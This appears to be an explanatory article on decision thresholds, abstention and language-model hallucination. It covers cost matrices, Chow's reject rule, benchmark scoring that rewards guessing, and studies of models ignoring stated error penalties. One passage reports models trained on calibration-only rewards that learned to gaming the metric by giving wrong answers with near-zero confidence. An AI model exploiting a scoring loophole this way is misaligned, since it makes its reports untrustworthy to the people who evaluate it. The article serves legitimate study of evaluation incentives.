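# Decision thresholds tuned to one set of costs and used under another

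## How costs and probabilities set the point at which to act

A decision threshold is the probability, or the score, above which a system takes an action. Spam filters, smoke detectors, hospital alarms and language models that can reply "I don't know" all have one. Each system acts on an uncertain estimate, such as how likely a message is to be spam or an answer is to be correct. A designer, a training procedure or a software default sets the cutoff on that estimate. The right cutoff depends on the payoff structure, meaning the gains and losses attached to each pairing of an action with what turns out to be true. A threshold fitted to the payoffs of one setting (the source setting) can therefore be badly wrong in another (the target setting), even when the model is equally good in both.

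Suppose a bank's model puts the chance that a card payment is fraudulent at 10%. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives plausible payoffs for approving or refusing it. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth 20 dollars, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs 20 dollars, because it annoys a customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of its value, while approving a fraudulent one loses the whole sum. For a 50-dollar purchase, refusal has an expected value of minus 16 dollars and approval about minus 4, so the bank should approve. For a 1,000-dollar purchase with the same 10% chance of fraud, refusal still comes to minus 16 dollars but approval comes to minus 82, so the bank should refuse, even though the payment is 90% likely to be legitimate. The two options have equal expected value at a fraud probability of about 23%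 for the small purchase and roughly 4% for the large one, and the bank should refuse only above those cutoffs.

### The cost matrix and the threshold

A cost matrix assigns a cost to each of the four possible outcomes of a yes-or-no decision. A "positive" case is one that calls for the action, such as a fraudulent payment or a patient who has the infection.

| | Case is positive | Case is negative |
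|---|---|---|
| Act | correct action, $C_{TP}$ | false alarm, $C_{FP}$ |
| Do not act | missed case, $C_{FN}$ | correct restraint, $C_{TN}$ |

Let $p$ be the probability that the case is positive, and suppose for now that correct decisions are free. Acting goes wrong only if the case is negative, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Holding back goes wrong only if the case is positive, at an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Acting is the cheaper choice when $(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}$, which rearranges to

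$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}.$$

The threshold depends only on the cost ratio $r$, which is the cost of a missed case divided by the cost of a false alarm, and it equals $1/(1+r)$. Equal costs give a threshold of 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 0.1, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, to 0.01. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 0.8. Needing only the ratio is convenient in practice, because people who cannot assign a cost to a missed diagnosis can often say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one.

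Correct decisions are seldom free, though. The bank gains something from a payment it rightly approves, and a surgeon's correct operation still costs money. Elkan gives the general form:

$$t^* = \frac{C_{FP} - C_{TN}}{(C_{FP} - C_{TN}) + (C_{FN} - C_{TP})}.$$

The numerator is how much more it costs to act on a negative case than to leave it alone. The second bracket in the denominator is how much more it costs to miss a positive case than to catch it. So this is the simple formula again, with the cost of each error measured relative to the right decision about the same case.

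Elkan's two reasonableness conditions require a mistake to cost more than the correct decision: $C_{FP} > C_{TN}$ and $C_{FN} > C_{TP}$. If exactly one condition fails, the best decision is the same at every probability, so there is no threshold to tune. If only the first fails, acting is never the worse choice, and the best policy is to act on every case. If only the second fails, the best policy is never to act.

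Multiplying every entry by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every entry, does not change the decisions. Perello Nieto's *Introduction to Optimal Decision Making* gives an example in which a catch gains 2, a miss costs 3, a false alarm costs 13 and correct restraint gains 7. The threshold is 20/25, or 0.8. Adding 7 to each cost and then dividing by 20 leaves it at 0.8.

The easier mistake is to measure different entries in a cost matrix from different starting points. The German credit dataset, a collection of loan applicants, came with a matrix that assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to turning away someone who would repay, and 0 to either correct decision. Elkan objects that no money moves when a loan is denied, whoever the applicant is, so both entries for denial must be equal. On a consistent baseline, denial costs 0 in both columns and a good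 loan costs minus 1, meaning it earns 1. Both matrices put the cutoff for denial at a one-in-six chance of default, because the correction subtracts 1 from both entries for applicants who would repay. But the matrices give different totals. On the consistent baseline, a bank with one applicant in each of the four cells loses 4, while a bank that makes four good loans earns 4. The gap is 8, but the faulty matrix puts it at 6. A faulty matrix can thus give the right cutoff but the wrong difference in cost between two settings.

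### Declining to answer

Many systems can also abstain, which means declining to answer because the answer may be wrong. (Refusal, which means declining a request because helping may do harm, has a different payoff structure.) Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best abstention rule for pattern-recognition systems, where abstaining is called rejection.

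Say a correct answer earns 1 point, an error costs $L$ points and an abstention scores 0. A system whose answer is correct with probability $p$ expects $p - L(1-p)$ from giving it. That is better than 0 when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

Answering is therefore worthwhile when the probability of being correct is above 0.5 for a penalty of 1, above 0.8 for a penalty of 4, and above 0.9 for a penalty of 9. To set a threshold of $t$, the penalty for an error should be $t/(1-t)$. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating both numbers in a test's instructions, so that the model is given the confidence level required for answering. (The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives a penalty of 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) Some exams for people also penalize wrong answers, including India's JEE and, in earlier years, the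 American SAT and GRE.

Chow's rule is more usually stated with costs of 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an error and $c$ for an abstention. The system should then answer when $p$ exceeds $1-c$. The two versions agree when $c = 1/(1+L)$, so an abstention cost of 0.2 matches an error penalty of 4. With only two possible answers, the system should say yes when the probability of "yes" is above $1-c$, say no when it is below $c$, and abstain in between (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that $c$ has to be below 0.5 for abstaining to be useful, since a coin toss between two answers has an average cost of 0.5.

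That band is symmetrical because both errors cost the same. In *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, Hu (2011) derives the two cutoffs for unequal errors. If a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 9 and handing the case to a person costs 0.45, the system should leave cases alone when $p$ is below 0.05, act when it is above 0.55 and hand over the rest. The band disappears once a handover costs 0.9, because the better of the other two options never has an expected cost above 0.9, which it reaches at $p = 0.1$. A single cutoff on confidence in the more likely answer cannot reproduce this rule, because it treats a 90% "yes" and a 90% "no" alike.

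A designer can apply any of these rules in separate code after the model has produced its probability, or build the penalty into training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier methods that train language models by reward, with a fixed penalty for wrong answers. TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. With both methods, each trained model has one operating point, a particular balance between how often it answers and how often it is right. Changing that balance requires a different model or some other way of shifting the cutoff.

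### The price of a wrong threshold

How much does it matter if the cutoff is off? Go back to free correct decisions and subtract the expected cost of not acting from that of acting:

$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} - p\,C_{FN} = (C_{FP} + C_{FN})(t^* - p).$$

The difference is zero at the right threshold $t^*$ and grows in a straight line on both sides. A wrong threshold changes the decision only for cases whose probability lies between it and $t^*$. Each of those cases costs an extra

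$$(C_{FP} + C_{FN})\,|p - t^*|,$$

and every other case costs exactly what it did before.

Suppose a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 9, so that $t^* = 0.1$, and $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a threshold at $t$, the average cost per case is the area under $9p$ from 0 to $t$ plus the area under $1-p$ from $t$ to 1, or $4.5t^2 + (1-t)^2/2$. This is 0.45 at the right threshold of 0.1. With the same model and the default threshold of 0.5, it is 1.25, nearly three times as much.

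The model with its default cutoff does much worse than a system that has no model and raises the alarm on every case. Such a system never misses and raises a false alarm half the time, for an average cost of 0.50. Small errors in the threshold, however, add little cost. With evenly spread probabilities, the excess cost is $(C_{FP} + C_{FN})(t - t^*)^2/2$, which grows with the square of the error. Estimating the cost ratio as 4 when it is 9 gives a cutoff of 0.2 instead of 0.1, which adds only 0.05 per case, compared with 0.80 for the default. A rough estimate of the ratio is therefore good enough here.

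The harm from using the wrong threshold depends on how many cases have probabilities between it and the right one, and real probabilities are rarely spread evenly. If a model puts nearly every case below 0.05 or above 0.95, thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 lead to nearly the same decisions. Those thresholds lead to opposite decisions about most cases if most probabilities are around 0.3.

*A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) calculates the cost of using the wrong cutoff in a worked example from structural inspection. Inspectors measure an electrical potential and use the reading to decide whether to repair. The best cutoff, −0.31 volts, gives an expected total cost of €1.4 million. With the same sensor and structure, a cutoff of −0.2515 volts, which an earlier paper had recommended, gives €1.9 million, 34% more.

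For a system that may abstain, the same subtraction shows that a wrong decision to answer or abstain loses $(1+L)\,|p - t^*|$ points on average. Suppose an error loses 4 points and a model answers every question. A guess with 10% confidence then loses 3.5 points on average. If confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, answering everything scores −1.5 per question, while answering only above 0.8 scores 0.1. But the higher threshold reduces coverage, the share of questions that the system answers, from 100% to 20%, and a user who does not mind mistakes much would find the system nearly useless.

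### What a cutoff on a raw score contains

All of this assumes that $p$ is a calibrated probability. Many systems produce only a score, and somebody picks a cutoff on it because it gave good results at the time. A cutoff chosen this way combines the effects of the costs, the base rate and the score's calibration in a single number.

The base rate is the share of cases in a population that are truly positive. Its part in the decision is easiest to see in terms of odds, the form in which Hu states the general rule. Write $\pi$ for the base rate. With free correct decisions, the system should act when

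$$\frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{positive})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{negative})} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}}.$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a piece of evidence turns up in positive cases than in negative ones. If the ratio is 9 and half of all cases are positive, a case with that evidence has a 90% chance of being positive. If only 1% of all cases are positive, the chance is 8.3%. When a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 10% at either base rate, so the right decision is to act in the first situation and hold back in the second.

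The formula for $t^*$ contains no base rate. A change in the population alters how probable a positive case is, given the evidence, but not how probable it must be to justify acting. A cutoff on the evidence itself, or on a score that tracks it, depends on both the costs and the base rate, so different combinations of the two can give the same cutoff. For example, acting at a likelihood ratio above 11 is the right rule for a base rate of 1% and a cost ratio of 9, and also for a base rate of one in twelve and equal costs. A hospital or firm that inherits only the number 11 cannot tell which of these it was for.

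Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the cases given a probability of 70% turn out positive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites the statistician A. P. Dawid's 1982 version for weather forecasts, in which it should rain on about a fraction $t$ of the days given a forecast of $t$, for every value of $t$. Discrimination is how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones, whatever the threshold. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated but has no discrimination. If a good forecaster's probabilities are all squared, their ranking stays the same but they are no longer calibrated.

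Elkan's example of a classifier that ranks cases well but gives bad probabilities is naive Bayes, which treats each piece of evidence as independent of the rest. Because it counts overlapping evidence more than once, its probabilities come out too close to 0 or 1, but the order of the cases tends to be right. Elkan advises looking for the cutoff on the score that corresponds in the data to the desired threshold, without assuming that the two numbers are the same. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010), a paper on filtering bad edits, supports this advice. It varied the cost of a false alarm from 1 to 50 times that of a miss, computed the theoretical threshold each time, and reports that a cutoff found by search on held-out data gave a lower cost.

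Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, show how much more the choice of cutoff can matter than the choice of model. They compare a naive Bayes model with a decision tree on one dataset. The naive Bayes model discriminates better, ranking a random positive case above a random negative one 79% of the time, against 67% for the tree. But its probabilities have a larger average squared error, 0.33 against 0.24. They then vary the relative costs evenly over the whole range and set the cutoff in three ways.

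| How the cutoff is set | Expected loss, naive Bayes | Expected loss, decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Equal to the threshold the costs call for | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| So that the share of cases flagged follows the costs | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The tree does better in the first two rows, where the score is used as a probability. In the last row, where only the ranking matters, the naive Bayes model goes from the worst result in the table to the best. This is a single dataset with made-up costs, so the sizes of the gaps mean little, but the reversal shows that a model that looks poor may rank cases well and just have a bad cutoff.

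Costs, base rate and calibration can each change without the others when a system moves to a new setting. Costs change when someone uses the same predictions about the same people for a new purpose. The base rate changes with the population, and a model that keeps reporting its old probabilities is then no longer calibrated. Calibration can also fail in the same population, for example because of a new sensor or further training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so after it. Both a new base rate and scores that have drifted from frequencies can be corrected for without changing the model's weights. Discrimination may also get worse in a new setting, but moving the cutoff does not restore it.

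Calibration does not have to be perfect everywhere. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out, if the threshold is 0.8, the decision depends only on whether $p$ is above 0.8, so mistaking 0.88 for 0.96 does no harm. This makes a change of costs riskier than it looks, because a model may have been reliable around its old threshold, where people checked it, but quite unreliable around the new one, where no decisions had depended on its accuracy.

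### Thresholds inside common metrics

Someone who tunes a system to a performance metric also adopts the threshold it implies, often without noticing. Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, counts a false alarm and a miss as equally bad, so for yes-or-no decisions it implies a threshold of 0.5. Olaya, Verbeke and colleagues (2021), in *To do or not to do*, derive this from the fact that the most accurate choice is the more probable class, which has a probability above one half when there are only two. The common practice of picking the most probable class applies the same rule to any number of classes, and *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) stresses that it is optimal only when all errors cost the same. The result can be absurd for a rare disease, where the most accurate alarm never sounds if no patient's probability reaches 50%.

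Accuracy implies a threshold of 0 for choosing between answering and abstaining. A right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. The penalty $L$ is therefore zero, and so is $L/(1+L)$. Any answer with some chance of being right beats an abstention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves this for any beliefs the test-taker has about the correct answer. Accuracy gives a threshold of 0.5 when the alternative to "yes" is a "no" that is penalized equally if wrong, and 0 when the alternative is an abstention that scores no better than a mistake.

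The Youden index, which is popular in medicine, adds the share of positive cases caught to the share of negative cases rightly left alone. Maximising it amounts to acting whenever $p$ exceeds the base rate. At a base rate of 1%, that means treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and at 20% as four times as bad, even though the harm to a patient may be the same in both cases. In the structural inspection example, the Youden index does not pick the cheapest cutoff. For metrics such as the F-score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of positive cases caught, no formula in the costs gives the threshold, so one has to try many cutoffs and keep the best.

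*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compares two of these implied thresholds. It tests commercial products that look up documents before they answer, and it scores every response twice, once by plain accuracy and once with 4 points off for each error, which sets the threshold at 0.8. The products are given neither rule, so the test measures how willing they are to answer as shipped. A product that guesses at 10% confidence gains 0.1 points on average under the first score and loses 3.5 under the second. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that scoring by plain accuracy across the field's main tests is part of the reason language models still state falsehoods with confidence.

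## Question answering by models selected for accuracy

A developer who picks the most accurate language model is in effect picking for a threshold of zero, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score nothing. Some users will lose much more from a wrong answer than from no answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a preprint from September 2025, uses this mismatch to explain why models keep hallucinating, or confidently stating plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech published the final version, with an added experiment, in *Nature* in April 2026.

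Their opening example is the question "What does PGGB stand for?", which they put to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek in November 2025. All three models made something up, such as "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". (The letters belong to the Production Guild of Great Britain.)

The paper also makes a claim, separate from thresholds, about where such errors come from. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that such a model will produce falsehoods even if the text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach the model to abstain on such questions. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, said in a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that nothing in principle stops developers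 from reducing these errors to zero. The paper's claim about thresholds is that the usual way of scoring models rewards developers for leaving the errors in.

### What the main benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined four influential leaderboards in June 2025 to see how common this scoring is. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, were collections of existing tests. The others were SWE-bench, which tests models on repairs to real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The four leaderboards contained ten different benchmarks, nine of which grade responses as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

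The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user gets a 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets a 5 or 6, so a model that admits it does not know the answer could score lower than one that makes an answer up.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and some tests do reward abstention. Humanity's Last Exam reports a calibration error next to its accuracy. But Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, with 0% confidence each time, and have a calibration error of zero. They argue that adding more specialist hallucination tests will change little as long as the headline numbers are calculated the same way.

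Wei and colleagues designed SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, to grade each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024). They wanted models to skip questions they were unsure of, but developers often report only accuracy, which doesn't separate wrong answers from skipped questions. Kalai and colleagues ran two of OpenAI's smaller models on the test.

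| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

Per 100 questions, o4-mini gives about 5 more correct answers than GPT-5-mini, but also about 56 more wrong ones. It is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about a twelfth as much harm as a correct answer does good. The pattern is the same in a separate run reported in OpenAI's web announcement of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, where o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong.

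The team then repeated the test with an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini now answered nearly everything. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, just above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. In every 100 questions, it answered about 62 that it had previously skipped, but gained only about 6 more correct answers, a success rate of roughly 9%. GPT-5-mini had looked less accurate because it used a higher threshold for answering, and skipping those questions was sensible for anyone who cares much at all about errors.

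### An experiment with the scoring rule in the question

The main experiment tests whether a developer who follows the headline score would adopt a technique that reduces hallucination. Kalai and colleagues used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four frontier models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (The guide to their code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) In this technique, the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. The system gives the first answer if they agree and otherwise replies "I don't know".

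The team first asked the questions without mentioning any scoring. They then added a scoring rule to each question, an arrangement they call an open rubric. The rule gave an abstention 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct answer. These percentages match the confidence thresholds for error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, because a model offered 75% credit for abstaining should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A model gains nothing by abstaining for zero credit, so in that case the team had it choose the better of its two answers instead.

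The table shows each result without the technique and then with it. Each error rate is the model's accuracy minus its score under a 1-point penalty per error.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Errors, no rule stated | Accuracy, stated penalty of 0 | Score, stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71% → 73% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50% → 51% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
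| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 51% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46% → 47% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With no rule stated, the technique removed 19 of Gemini 3 Pro's 28 errors per 100 questions, but also 10 correct answers. A developer watching accuracy would see it fall from 71% to 61% and probably leave the technique out. The same is true for the other three models. But for all four, the technique is worth using once the penalty for an error is more than about half the reward for a correct answer.

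When the rule was stated, the technique improved every model's score at every penalty. At zero penalty, the gains were only 1 or 2 points and came from choosing between two answers, so they do not show that abstaining has stopped lowering accuracy.

An unstated penalty also favors the technique. If graders deduct 1 point per error without telling the model, the technique still raises Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.43 to 0.52. Stating the penalty lets the model adjust its threshold. When scoring wasn't mentioned, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions, and its accuracy was 12 points below GPT-5's. With a stated penalty of zero, the gap shrank to 4 points, so about two thirds of the apparent difference in knowledge was a difference in willingness to guess.

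At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the technique scored below zero, the score a model would get by never answering. So fewer than 75% of the answers they gave at a penalty of 3 were correct, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence, but the score alone does not show whether a model's confidence is too high or whether its confidence is reasonable and it fails to apply the stated cutoff. The models did react to the rule, abstaining more as the threshold rose in all cases but one, but they did not react enough.

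When no rule is stated, the models' answers score about −0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro, −0.53 for Claude Opus 4.5, −0.83 for GPT-5 and −0.92 for Grok 4 under a penalty of 3. Under a penalty of 9, the scores range from about −1.8 to −3.7, and the technique does not bring any of the four models above zero.

These results cover one technique on one set of questions, SimpleQA, which were chosen because they were difficult for GPT-4. Everyday questions are generally easier, so the model's confidence will fall between a threshold of zero and the one a user needs on fewer of them, and the loss per question should be smaller.

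### Do leaderboards shape behavior?

The experiment shows which choice scores higher, but not that developers make that choice. Kalai and colleagues write that developers effectively optimize scores at every stage, including when they select data and algorithms. As evidence that the surveyed benchmarks get attention, they note that Google and OpenAI publish results on many of them. The claim is plausible, but this evidence is indirect, and their own comparison of small models counts against a strong version of the claim. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini, even though the newer model was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA. OpenAI's announcement of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* says more carefully that evaluations set the wrong incentives but do not directly cause hallucinations.

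The link is tighter when a benchmark's questions are also used for training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) discusses this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A response without a matching number earns zero reward, so training never favors abstaining over guessing. The paper argues that changing a benchmark's scoring affects training only when the benchmark is also used as training data.

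There is direct evidence that the rewards used in training matter. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares a model before training with versions trained on different rewards. It measures calibration error as the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Reward in training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
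| None (before training) | 31% | 0.53 |
| Correct answers only | 44% | 0.46 |
| Mild penalty for overconfidence | 48% | 0.30 |
| Medium penalty | 56% | 0.23 |
| Heaviest penalty | 65% | 0.14 |

The model was already badly overconfident before this training, and rewarding correct answers alone left most of that overconfidence in place. This fits the claim that scoring preserves errors it did not cause. The penalties greatly reduced overconfidence, and accuracy also rose in these runs.

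Two other rewards in the comparison scored only how well the stated confidence matched the outcome. Models trained with them got fewer than 1% of answers right, but their calibration error fell below 0.01 because they had learned to give wrong answers with almost no confidence. Kalai and colleagues describe this loophole in calibration scores.

These results show that rewarding correctness alone does little to reduce overconfidence, but that adding a penalty can reduce it. They don't measure how much of a commercial model's guessing comes from leaderboards.

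### Benchmarks that penalize errors

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 deduct points for wrong answers, but the size of the penalty varies. The best known is probably *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It contains 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. It deducts one point for a wrong answer, the same amount it awards for a correct one, so the score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a "net score" that uses the same reward and penalty.

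*Good Memory Has ECC* (2026), a memory test for models that process images and video, asks its questions under two sets of payoffs and states the points and the resulting threshold. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* instead discourages abstention by telling the model, "This is a guessing game, not a test."

| Test | Correct | Wrong | Answer above | What the instructions mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
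| Epoch AI's SimpleQA Verified | 1 | 0 | 0% | No penalty for errors |
| *Good Memory Has ECC*, lenient version | 3 | −1 | 25% | Points and threshold |
| AA-Omniscience | 1 | −1 | 50% | Abstaining beats a wrong answer |
| *Good Memory Has ECC*, strict version | 1 | −4 | 80% | Points and threshold |
| *Why RAGs Hallucinate* | 1 | −4 | 80% | Nothing about scoring |

The choice of penalty depends partly on what produces a usable ranking. When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, only 3 of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that never answered would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that a later version could cut the penalty to 0.5. That would lower the threshold from a half to a third for reasons unrelated to how much errors harm users.

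Scores have risen quickly since then. The first leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8 points. Gemini 3 Pro soon scored 13, mainly because of its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. GPT-6 Astra led a later Artificial Analysis leaderboard with 44. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 67 points and 79% accuracy.

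The top score seems to have risen because models know more, not because they guess less when they don't know. Claude Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67 and 79% accuracy, so it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it does not get right. The same calculation gives about half for Claude 4.1 Opus a year earlier. The two shares are not strictly comparable, because the questions have changed and those that a better model still misses may be unusually deceptive.

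Other developers' models behave very differently. Artificial Analysis finds that Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon give wrong answers to only 4% of the questions they fail to get right. At an earlier stage of the leaderboard, when GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 17%. A low rate alone does not make a model good, since a model that never answers has a rate of zero and some very small models also have low rates.

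Which model is best depends on the penalty for errors. If the penalty were 9 points instead of 1, Claude Fable 5.2, which ranks first, would score about −29 with the same answers. Gemini 4 Carbon would beat that if it got more than about 5% of the questions right. So a hospital or law firm that picks the top model in this table is relying on a confidence threshold of 50%, which is much better than the threshold of zero implied by accuracy but may still be far too low.

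The more prominent rankings have also begun to penalize errors. Version 4.0 of the company's composite index dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the right-or-wrong tests in the 2025 survey, and added AA-Omniscience. Another of its tests, Harvey LAB-AA, covers legal work and gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

### Stakes that users leave unstated

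Stating a rule in the question removes the ambiguity from a test, but most conversations contain no such rule. Kalai and colleagues concede, without giving figures, that users rarely specify a confidence threshold, and they count this as an advantage of tests without a stated rule. The stakes also vary too much for one penalty to fit every question. In their example, an invented expansion of an acronym is less harmful than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. OpenAI's public guidelines for its models' behavior only rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is compatible with any threshold above zero.

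Users may indicate that they prefer no answer to a wrong one without putting a number on that preference, and models do not always comply. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a prompt that asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. AA-Omniscience also instructs models to admit when they do not know an answer, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Yet at launch, Jackson and colleagues found that all but one of the 36 models attempted at least 65% of the questions, although none got more than 39% right.

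A model that does well when a test states the penalty can therefore still have an unsuitable threshold in ordinary use, where its training determines how readily it guesses. To avoid this, the preprint suggests putting the confidence target in the system message, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before any user types. A hospital could then state the stakes once for everyone who uses its chatbot. Whether that works depends on how closely the model's answers follow the stated target.

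## Telling a language model that mistakes now cost more

When a hospital tells a chatbot in its instructions how serious errors are, the model's weights don't change. If the instruction works, a higher stated penalty for errors should make the model decline the questions it is least sure of and still answer the rest. Tests from 2025 and 2026 find that a prompt can greatly change how often a model abstains, but that the size of the stated penalty often has little effect.

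A model can abstain more often without following a threshold. Suppose it declines 90% of questions whenever a prompt mentions abstaining. It will look suitably careful when an error loses 9 points and the threshold is 90%. But it will still decline 90% of questions when an error loses 1 point, although it should then answer any question it is more than 50% sure of. A model that follows the threshold answers every question where its probability of being correct is above the stated value and declines the rest, so its decisions must change when that value does.

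### Payoffs stated as points

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave language models multiple-choice questions and told them the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and no answer. In the most extreme case, a wrong answer lost a point and a correct one earned nothing, so answering could never raise the score. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models declined to answer only 6% to 42% of the questions.

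The models could do the arithmetic. When Wu and colleagues replaced the question with a bare gamble on one of four boxes, under the same payoffs, the models declined 93% to 99% of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models can answer questions, estimate confidence and weigh expected values, but have trouble combining the three. As remedies, the researchers tried a single prompt that listed the three steps in order, and a chain of separate prompts in which the model first answered without seeing any scoring, then rated its confidence, and then decided whether to submit the answer.

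The table gives average scores for six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A perfect score is 1, and a model that never answers gets 0. MedQA consists of questions from medical licensing exams.

| Prompt | MedQA, +1 / −8 | GPQA, +1 / −8 | MedQA, +8 / −1 | GPQA, +8 / −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring not mentioned | −0.62 | −3.66 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Scoring stated | −0.57 | −3.47 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
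| Three steps in one prompt | −0.60 | −3.43 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Three separate prompts | −0.16 | −1.31 | 0.76 | 0.36 |

Telling the models the scoring rule recovered very little of the loss when wrong answers carried a large penalty, and listing the steps in one prompt did no better overall. Splitting the steps into separate prompts helped a lot, though the average score was still below the zero a model would get by never answering. Separate prompts hurt slightly when the penalty was small. If a correct answer scores +8 and a wrong one −1, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 11%, and even a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. The models should therefore have answered every question, and any procedure that led them to abstain could only lower their scores.

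These models are now old, but newer ones have shown the same weakness. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the stated penalty for an error from 0.1 to 100 points, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining. The confidence threshold for answering should therefore rise from 9% to 99%. Models such as Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 abstained at nearly the same rate over the whole range. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

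A model can be right to keep its abstention rate constant when the penalty for errors changes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a strong model is right so often that it should answer nearly everything under most of these penalties. A constant abstention rate is much harder to defend on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models got most of their answers wrong. Stated confidence should not change with the penalty, because a larger penalty does not make an answer less likely to be correct. Wang and colleagues nevertheless count it against the models that their stated confidence stayed the same.

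Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, separated the penalty for errors from the reward for abstaining. If a correct answer earns $a$ points, an error loses $b$ and an abstention earns $g$, answering pays when $pa - (1-p)b > g$, or

$$p > \frac{b+g}{a+b}.$$

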